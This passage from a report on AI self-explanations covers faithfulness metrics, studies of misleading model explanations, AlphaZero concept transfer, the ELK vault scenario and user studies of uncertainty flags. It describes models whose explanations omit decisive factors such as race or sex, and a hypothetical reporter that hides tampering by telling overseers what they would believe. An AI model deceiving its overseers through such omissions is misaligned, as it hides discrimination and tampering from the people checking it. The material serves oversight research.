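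An explicit rule can make a behaviour much more stable. When training gave no indication of when to write "Thanks for the question", the share of responses containing the phrase ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to include it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A rule about admitting failure would be harder to learn, because the model has to judge for itself whether it has failed.

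These were mostly small models. Admission rates also varied widely in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but their accuracy varied more too. After every training run, developers should measure how often the model flags its failures, because a stable accuracy score gives little assurance that it still flags them.

### Scoring an explanation for what it leaves out

Researchers can also estimate an omission without asking the model about it. Early scores were designed for a *rationale*, a selection of words or facts from the input that supposedly led to the output. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to its original answer, $x$ is the full input and $r$ is the rationale, then

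$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with the rationale removed. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because it supports the answer by itself, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the answer loses its support without it.

Suppose a loan system assigns a 0.90 probability to refusing an applicant, and its explanation mentions only the applicant's existing debt. Given the debt alone, the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Given everything except the debt, the probability is 0.80, so comprehensiveness is only 0.10. The debt is enough to produce a refusal, but so is the information the explanation left out.

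These scores don't apply directly to an explanation in free prose, and an application with most of its facts deleted is unlike anything the system normally sees. The prediction tests described earlier are more flexible. Mayne and colleagues call their version *normalised simulatability gain*:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}}{1 - \text{accuracy without it}}$$

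If an observer predicts 70 of 100 answers correctly without the explanations and 80 with them, the gain is 10 out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 33%. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

An explanation can improve predictions and still omit an influence that the test questions never varied. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define completeness in a way that covers any such influence. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the written reasoning and $A$ the answer. The reasoning is complete if

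$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

This quantity is the information, in bits, that the prompt still carries about the answer once the reasoning is known.

Suppose a prompt contains a hint that is equally likely to point to option A or option B, and the model always follows it. If the reasoning reads the same either way, it leaves A and B equally likely, while the prompt determines the answer, so the reasoning omits one bit. If the model states in its reasoning which option the hint pointed to, the reasoning omits nothing. If it does so in half of all cases, the average omission is half a bit. A low score can be misleading, though. A model that answers A whatever the prompt contains would score zero with any reasoning, because its answer never varies.

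Jia and colleagues estimate completeness by blocking the answer's direct access to the prompt and measuring how much the answer's probabilities change. This measure is unreliable when the model is nearly certain of its answer, which is common after training. They prefer to compare how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's internal representations of the prompt and of the reasoning.

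They checked their scores on two models that differed in how often they acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Qwen3-8B did so 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. The sensitivity score ranked the two correctly, but another score, which measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning, ranked them the wrong way round. With only two models, a score that ranked them at random would be right half the time, so the check is weak evidence for the scores that passed it.

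### How well self-explanations predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues' February 2026 study is the broadest test of self-explanations by predictive gain. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for yes-or-no judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Each model explained its judgement, then judged a second case. In most of the datasets, this was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Five other models tried to predict the second judgement, with and without the explanation. The 7,000 pairs of cases covered health, business and ethics.

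The explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. For GPT-5.2, they raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from another company's model that had given the same answer. The substitutes provided 88–95% of the original gain, so most of it did not depend on self-knowledge. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, which is evidence that models have some access to their own workings. But an overseer could get most of the benefit by asking a different model why the answer might make sense.

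Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the Claude, Gemini and larger GPT-5 models they list. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing ahead and killing four men, and the car swerving and killing four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve.

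Another case involved what the paper calls a critical omission, where an explanation leaves out a feature that demonstrably affects the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her occupation and mentioning neither her race nor her marital status. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced executive whose other details were the same. Anyone using the explanation to check for discrimination would have found nothing wrong with the decision.

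The study gives no separate rate for critical omissions. Its rate of highly misleading explanations combines them with false claims and excludes any omission that did not fool all five predictors. The figures therefore do not show that only 6–15% of self-explanations omit something material.

For the Qwen models, explanations written for the user predicted behaviour better than the full reasoning traces, although the traces were more than five times as long. Young found that models acknowledge hints much more often in their reasoning than in their answers. These results are compatible because a short explanation can describe the main factors clearly but leave out an odd influence that appears once in several hundred words of reasoning. An overseer trying to predict ordinary decisions may prefer the short explanation, while one investigating a suspicious decision needs the trace.

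### Testing an explanation that admits uncertainty

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their metric cannot score explanations that express uncertainty. For example, when asked to choose between two crashes that would each kill five people, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing the first "arbitrarily", only because it had to choose. If this was true, the model should sometimes choose differently when asked again. Mayne and colleagues could not check this in the main study because they collected only one answer to each question.

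Suppose the model really would choose each case half the time. An observer who believes the explanation expects an even split, while one who hasn't read it is 90% confident that the model will choose the first case. If each must name a single answer, both will be right half the time, and the explanation will appear to add nothing. A fairer test would ask both observers for probabilities and compare them with the model's answers over many repeated trials. The average squared error, a standard score, would be 0.25 for the observer who believes the explanation and 0.41 for the one who hasn't read it.

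Asking a model the same question repeatedly would test whether its choice was arbitrary, but not whether its explanation was incomplete. A system could refuse the same loan a hundred times for a reason its explanations leave out. To test a flag such as "some smaller factors also played a part", researchers would need cases where they know what the explanation omits and can change that factor to see whether the decision changes. A useful flag would appear more often when the omitted factor affects the decision. The test would have to count false alarms as well as misses, since a model that added the flag to every explanation would never miss an omission.

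The closest existing evidence is the confidence ratings that models gave with their answers in Mayne and colleagues' study. Explanations improved prediction accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the model reported high confidence, 10.2 at medium and 4.5 at low. The pattern was consistent in the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 models but mixed in smaller open ones. The ratings did not track whether the answers were correct, so they seem to contain some information about the explanations. However, the models reported low confidence only about 2% of the time, and nobody asked them to rate how complete their explanations were.

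## Machine concepts that humans have no word for

Even a model that reported every influence on its decision would have to put each one into words, and some may have no name. The loan system's pattern of small withdrawals, which might appear in an explanation as "irregular spending", was an invented example. Chess offers real examples, because the best programs play far better than any person and may rely on ideas that people have never needed to name.

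AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without human games. It still learned many human chess concepts, which *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found can be predicted accurately from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that the program uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

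### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

To choose a move, AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves and replies. Schut and colleagues took the line of play that the search preferred and compared it with inferior lines from the same search. If a concept motivated the plan, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line. They represented a concept as a vector $v$ in the network's activations and solved

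$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \;\text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and inferior lines. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, favours a vector that uses few of the network's units. An all-zero vector would satisfy these conditions, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum gap. When a plan was meant to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them could have been arbitrary.

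This procedure needs no human labels, so it can find unfamiliar concepts, but it can also return noise. The researchers applied two filters. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed example positions to another AI agent that lacked the concept and checked whether it got better at similar positions. To test whether the concept was novel, they required its vector to contain information present in the activations from AlphaZero's own games but missing from those from human games. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts and the second removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

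Some of the discarded vectors were probably noise, but others may have been real concepts that are hard to teach. An overseer would particularly want to know about those, and the study can't show how common they are.

In one chess position from Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's exposed king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

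### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters had all won world championship titles of some kind. Each first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The researchers taught the concepts only through examples, without giving the players definitions.

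The scores below come from the 2023 preprint. The last column gives the numbers of puzzles that fit the percentages.

| Player | Before | After | Gain (percentage points) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 | 6, then 7, of 16 |

All four players improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That gain would be fairly unlikely by luck if the puzzles were independent tests and the two sets were equally hard. But several puzzles illustrated the same concept, so a player who grasped one idea could gain on all of them. The player who started lowest gained most and the one who started highest gained least, which would also happen if luck had affected the first scores.

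The study's most serious weakness is that it describes no control group. Another group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before taking the second test. If they had improved just as much, it would probably mean that the players had learned to expect quiet, counterintuitive moves, not that they had learned particular concepts.

The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, so it seems possible to teach at least part of a concept that nobody can define. The test of success is also useful because it only requires the learner and the machine to agree on new cases. But even after the lesson, some of the world's best players matched AlphaZero only about half the time. Chess also has an independent standard, since a good plan wins games, whereas a loan officer who studied a dozen refusals might learn to predict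 the next one without learning whether it was justified.

### The diamond in the vault

Schut and colleagues got their concepts from AlphaZero's activations and search results. It would be much easier to ask a system what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, why training a system to answer such questions may not produce honest answers.

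"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video people would approve of. Some sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast that the video will still show a diamond, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

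The obvious remedy is to train another component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal computation and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the correct answers for simple cases in which they are confident of what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that could result:

- **The direct translator** finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and converts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is.
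- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

In the training cases, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people make occasional mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them. The reporters give different answers only when the tampering would fool a person, and nobody can label those cases reliably.

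Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to improve the data. A trusted person could tamper with the vault and record what really happened. This would expose a reporter that imitated an ordinary observer, but might not expose one that imitated an observer careful enough to check for every trick a person could devise. AI assistants could teach people more about the vault, but the predictor might still exploit something that neither people nor assistants understood, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors.

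Training could also penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating the predictor's model of the world is simpler than simulating a whole human observer. But translation gets more complicated as that model grows larger and less like a human's, while a human observer remains equally hard to simulate. Beyond some point, the penalty would favour reporters that simulate the observer.

These are worst-case arguments. The researchers reject a method if they can describe any plausible system on which it would fail, so their counterexamples don't show that failure is likely in practice. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

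### Whether "no human concept fits" escapes the problem

Suppose the reporter could also answer "no human concept fits what happened". This would be a judged flag for concept mismatch, and it seems to free the reporter from having to translate concepts that have no human equivalent. The table compares how the two reporters would use this answer when asked what happened to the diamond.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
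|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond in place | "It stayed there" | "It stayed there" |
| Ordinary theft | A thief taking it | "A thief took it" | "A thief took it" |
| An unfamiliar process removes it | Baffling images | "No human concept fits" | "No human concept fits" |
| An unfamiliar process removes it | Diamond in place | "No human concept fits" | "It stayed there" |

The extra answer does not solve the problem. People can label the first three rows, and the reporters agree on all of them. In the fourth row, the simulator omits the flag because a person watching that video would see no need for it. An overseer who tested the flag on strange-looking cases would find that it worked well, and might then trust its absence when a video looked normal.

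A reporter could also use the flag too often. When people can't describe what happened, they can't easily prove that a human concept would have fitted, so the flag is a safe answer to any hard question. Developers could penalise the reporter for using the flag in cases that people understand, but this would not show whether it used the flag properly in other cases.

The flag is more useful if it applies only to how something happened. Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to questions that already make sense to people, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", which makes sense however exotic the theft. They don't require the system to explain an unfamiliar technology, and would even accept "it just happened by chance" as an explanation of how, provided the overseer learned that the diamond's appearance on camera did not have its usual cause. So "No, and no human concept fits the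 way it left" would be an adequate answer, but "no human concept fits" alone would not, because the overseer still wouldn't know whether the diamond was in the room.

The Alignment Research Center's later proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, suggests identifying "the diamond remains in the vault" with the normal reason for a diamond to appear on camera. A monitor would learn from trusted cases how the predictor comes to forecast a diamond on camera, and raise an alarm when the predictor reaches that forecast in a different way. The alarm would be based on measurement, so it wouldn't depend on the reporter's choice of words or need a name for the unusual cause. Harmless changes, such as a new type of camera, could also trigger it, so someone would still have to investigate each alarm.

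### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for machine concepts instead of extending the meanings of existing ones. A familiar label encourages readers to assume they already understand the concept. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a network unit whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues would label the unit's concept as the machine's own version of sentiment, to remind readers that it probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet identified.

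One objection is that ordinary language can already describe anything at sufficient length. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true but think such long descriptions are impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat". Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway, but Hewitt and colleagues expect the concepts of superhuman systems to move further from human ones.

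The chess evidence on this second objection is mixed. AlphaZero acquired many human concepts without human data. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested a different chess model, which plays at grandmaster level. The tests detected human concepts with up to about 85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% in a late one. The model may still use those concepts in its later layers in a form that the tests could not detect.

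Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim teach a model a new word by adding a token to its vocabulary. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Using pairs of responses, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't, they adjust the new token's embedding until including the word in a prompt produces responses that show the concept. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

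Most of the researchers' first tests taught human concepts, such as a required length, to Google's Gemma model, but one started from Gemma's own concept of a good response. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a word for this kind of "good" on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was the extreme opposite of "good", Gemma refused on safety grounds. Gemma often scored refusals lowest, so the word had revealed something about how Gemma scores responses. The effect was modest, with responses to requests for "extremely good" answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scale, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good".

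Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then tested words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. They measured how much of the gap each word closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{usual score}}$$

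They also asked Gemma what each word meant, and put its description or its synonyms into the prompt in place of the word.

| What the prompt contained | Average gap closed |
|---|---|
| The learned word | 92% |
| A long description based on the model's answers | 83% |
| The best of the model's synonyms | 39% |
| The model's first synonym | 25% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an explanation in English. However, a description can pass this test by producing the right behaviour without being a correct definition. The description of the wrong-answer word closed 127% of the gap. It included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters, cut answers short, misspell things or refuse to engage. All of these make answers worse, but the training examples were simply incorrect answers, so a reader who took the description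 as a definition would misunderstand the concept.

Single words could be even more misleading. If an AI system described its style as "lack", few readers would guess that it meant brevity. Yet in an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it reduced the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

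Some of the other odd synonyms may come from the training method. Training for the word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and the model's synonyms for the word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. These synonyms did shorten the answers, but the starting point may explain the list as much as the concept does.

The words also don't always combine well, although being able to combine them was one of the main arguments for having them. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one word for short answers and another for child-friendly ones on a different model, Mistral 7B.

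| What the prompt contained | Gap closed, short | Gap closed, child-friendly |
|---|---|---|
| The learned word for that concept | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Both learned words | 84.5% | 23.4% |
| A plain English instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |

For short answers, the plain instruction did about as well as the learned word, and it did better for child-friendly ones. A new word may add little for concepts that people can already describe.

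People chose most of the concepts in these experiments. The best test of a concept without a ready description comes from a later experiment, in which Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability. The word produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. A learned word can thus give people some control over a property that is hard to describe in English. But they can use the word without learning what the property is, which an overseer usually needs to know before relying on the word.

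Researchers also need examples with and without a concept before they can train a word for it. The method that Schut and colleagues used could supply such examples for chess, but if a language model has a motive or strategy that nobody has noticed, somebody would have to find it before collecting examples.

### A flag for concept mismatch

In the meantime, explanations will keep using the nearest human term, and a flag could show how closely that term fits. Suppose the vault system relies on an internal signal that tracks whether the camera will continue to show a diamond. Engineers find the signal and label it "diamond secure" because it is nearly always on when the diamond is safe. Testers compare the signal with the diamond's true location in 10,000 simulated cases. In every case that involves tampering, a thief takes the diamond. The numbers are illustrative.

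| Test cases (illustrative) | Number | Signal matches "diamond secure" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 9,800 | 9,751 | 99.5% |
| Tampering visible on camera | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Tampering hidden from the camera | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All cases | 10,000 | 9,891 | 98.9% |

A flag that gave only the overall agreement of 98.9% would be accurate and dangerously reassuring. A signal that was permanently on would score 98%, because the diamond is safe in 98% of the cases. The real signal misses 60 of the 200 thefts, including 45 of the 50 that the camera doesn't show. A more useful flag would read:

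> The nearest human term for this signal is "diamond secure". The signal and the term agree in 99.5% of cases without tampering, 90% of cases where tampering is visible on camera, and 10% of cases where it is hidden. In most hidden cases, the signal stays on after the diamond has gone. The tests covered only tampering methods the testers knew about.

This flag gives the vault's owner a clear reason to send someone to check the diamond in person whenever hidden tampering is possible, though how well a lay reader would understand the flag is a separate question.

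Real figures can also fall when conditions change, though much less sharply. Lomasov and colleagues trained a simple detector to find "knight outposts" in their chess model's activations. These are strong squares where enemy pawns cannot easily dislodge a knight. The detector was 83.6% accurate on standard chess but 72.4% accurate on games in which the back-row pieces started in random places. They conclude that the model had memorised familiar patterns. Alternatively, the detector may have failed to adapt. A detector trained only on the randomised games did no better, at 72.5%, but it had few examples to learn from, since the whole randomised set contained 240 positions across six concepts. In either case, someone who knew only the 83.6% figure would trust the label too much in an unfamiliar game.

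The last line of the vault flag matters because testers can measure agreement only where they know the truth. They staged the 50 hidden thefts themselves, so the 10% figure cannot include a method nobody had thought of. A bank has a similar problem with "irregular spending". It could compare the term with the system's pattern across all its past applicants and find high agreement. But it would need a separate figure for groups such as people paid weekly in cash, because their small withdrawals might fit the pattern even though their spending is regular.

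## How readers respond when told an explanation is incomplete

The "diamond secure" flag would protect the diamond only if the vault's owner understood it and sent someone to look. A reader who sees such a flag may trust the system less, rely less on its answers when they are wrong, or be able to identify what the explanation leaves out. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavioural choice, so one can change without the other.

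A loan officer who reads "some smaller factors also played a part" in an AI's explanation of a refusal may become generally suspicious and overturn sound refusals along with unsound ones. An officer who could tell what information was missing would ask how much the omitted factors mattered in total.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied how people read explanations of a decision much like the bank's. A small neural network scored applications for a higher credit card limit, using six facts about each applicant. The researchers produced three common kinds of explanation for one applicant, Alex, who scored 31:

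- **Feature importance** shows how much each factor raised or lowered Alex's score.
- **A counterfactual** gives the smallest set of changes that would have led to a different outcome.
- **A response curve** (technically an individual conditional expectation, or ICE, curve) shows how the score would change if one factor varied and the others stayed the same.

Nine people with no training in machine learning looked at each explanation in turn. They had to say which three factors mattered most, whether a particular factor had helped or hurt, whether raising it would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. None of the explanations contained enough information to answer all four questions.

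Participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer to a question, they rarely noticed, and instead worked one out from their own assumptions. Four assumed that the feature-importance chart showed which way a factor should change, and concluded that a factor that had hurt the score needed to go up. But Alex's number of loans might have hurt the score by being too high. Seven took the factors in the counterfactual to be the most important ones. All nine judged importance from the slope or shape of the response curves, which show the effects of hypothetical changes, not how much each factor contributed to the actual score.

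Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky" because reading them correctly depends on hidden details of how they work. A reader can come away with a false belief even if everything in the explanation is true.

Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct their mistakes. The researchers put all three explanations, which together contained every answer, on one dashboard. Participants tended to settle on a favourite and use the others to confirm it, or ignore the ones that conflicted with it. One person had ranked the factors by their response curves, saw that the feature-importance chart seemed to match, and took this as evidence that the curves were a good guide to importance. A chatbot supplied the right explanation for each question but never the reason the first explanation couldn't answer it, so people often got the right information and kept their mistaken view of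 the first explanation.

### Telling readers what an explanation cannot support

The researchers then built a chatbot that addressed the mistake directly. A language model compares the user's question with the researchers' list of what each kind of explanation shows, how it works and what people can't infer from it. If the explanation on the screen can't answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why and supplies one that can.

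An online study tested the chatbot with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw one type of explanation, either feature importance or response curves. One group received the explanation with a brief note about what it shows. A second group could also question a reduced version of the chatbot, which pointed out unsupported inferences but gave no further explanation. A third group could question the full version. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants.

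Everyone then answered, without the chatbot, ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Questions answered correctly | Brief note only | Told what is unsupported, and why | Also given an explanation that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported questions, feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unsupported questions, response curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
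| Supported questions, feature importance | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

These effects are large. The brief note was a kind of built-in flag, but people who had only that note still gave a definite answer to 71% of the unsupported questions about feature importance and 84% of those about response curves.

The chatbot might simply have made people more suspicious. Someone who chose "cannot tell" every time would get all six unsupported questions right, but they would get the other four wrong. With the full chatbot, accuracy on those four rose by about 13 percentage points for both kinds of explanation, so people seem to have learned where the limits were. (The paper also gives overall accuracy, but some of those figures don't match the separate results. Scores of 67.6% on four questions and 28.7% on six average 44.3%, while the paper reports 49.3%.)

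The experiment had no group that received the second explanation without being told why the first one fell short. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because the approach had worked poorly in the interviews. But nine interviews are too few to rule out that the second explanation helps on its own, and it might account for much of the full chatbot's advantage. The chatbot groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and some of their improvement may have come from the extra practice.

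A bigger obstacle to using this method elsewhere is that it requires a list of the explanation's limits. Researchers can write one for feature importance, which has the same limits every time, but nobody could write a comparable list for a language model's account of its own reasoning, because the account may leave out something different each time.

Providers may also have a reason to avoid such flags. People who were told what feature importance could not support, but received nothing further, rated the same explanation as less detailed than people who had only the brief note did. A company that judged its explanations by user ratings might conclude that the flag had made them worse.

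### When experts simplify for novices

Experts who write for the public have a similar problem. *When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) compared lay people's responses to science articles written for the public and for experts. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports that readers trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to consult someone more knowledgeable after reading the popular articles. The researchers suggest that a simplified account can make readers feel they already have a fairly complete picture.

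This *easiness effect* is a problem for AI explanations because developers usually try to make them short and clear. The loan officer may feel better able to judge a refusal after reading three simple factors than after reading a page of figures, even though the three factors contain less of what the officer needs.

Warning readers may not be enough, although a British Psychological Society article on this kind of research recommends always alerting them to caveats and limitations. In 2025 a team at the University of Cologne found the easiness effect in video summaries of scientific studies. People understood the simpler videos better, but they also found them more credible and felt more able to evaluate the research themselves. Another video, shown beforehand to counter this bias, made no difference to how people evaluated the study.

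A warning given beforehand leaves readers to work out where it applies. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot intervened when someone was about to draw a particular unsupported conclusion, which may be why it worked better. However, the two studies measured different things, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Answers that admit uncertainty

Most experiments in which AI systems admit a limitation test admissions that an answer may be wrong, not that an explanation is incomplete. They are still informative because the researchers know which answers are wrong and can see whether the admission helped people avoid relying on them.

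Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right exactly half the time. In one of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

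| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |

Wrong AI answers lowered readers' accuracy a lot, and first-person hedges reversed a little under half of that drop. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis that separated right AI answers from wrong ones, but first-person hedges also significantly raised overall accuracy, from 63.9% to 72.8%. The improvement from impersonal hedges was smaller and not statistically significant.

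Trust changed less uniformly. First-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 on a five-point scale and made them less willing to use the system, but barely changed their ratings of its trustworthiness.

Some of the benefit seems to have come from people being more careful with every answer after seeing some hedges. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right on 43.6% of the questions, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. This general wariness is useful when people can look the answer up, but it would do less for a customer who doubts a reasoning summary and cannot open the full trace.

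Kim and colleagues also asked people why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to seem human or avoid liability. In fact, the researchers had assigned the hedges at random. It isn't surprising that people gave a reason when asked for one, but they couldn't tell from the hedge what the system was missing.

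*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) adapted this experiment for 192 people, with less encouraging results. It replaced the hedging phrases with visual displays of uncertainty: one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. None of them improved accuracy. Word shading increased agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When each step had a score, people opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. They seem to have used the detailed scores instead of checking for themselves.

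This study changed both the form of the flag and the underlying answers, so it was not a direct replication. The scores came from the language model, and such scores are often overconfident. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more detailed flag makes readers more careful.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that measured impressions instead of decisions. Each of 5,151 people saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with an indicator of high or low confidence, which was unrelated to whether the answer was right. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by almost exactly the same amount, so the indicator influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right.

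Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about what such indicators meant to them. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

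Readers may also find a stated limitation helpful without noticing an actual fault. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), 18 of 160 crowd workers commented that statements about confidence and limitations had improved their understanding. Some of the sources they saw did not match the answers, but none of their comments mentioned the mismatch.

### General and specific disclaimers

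A notice that an AI system can make mistakes is about the most general flag possible, and a company can easily put the same sentence under every answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and its standard warning did not change how they took its advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the particular false claims they read.

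General disclaimers sometimes work. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again, so the researchers could see whether the advice had helped or hurt. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left people to work out the final answer themselves. These interventions reduced reliance on bad advice, but mostly by reducing reliance on all advice. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more when they were wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they were right to.

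A disclaimer could make a system seem more trustworthy, though the evidence for this is thin. In a survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that some read an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. However, people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.26 from people who saw a banner at the top, so these ratings can't be a reliable measure of what disclaimers do.

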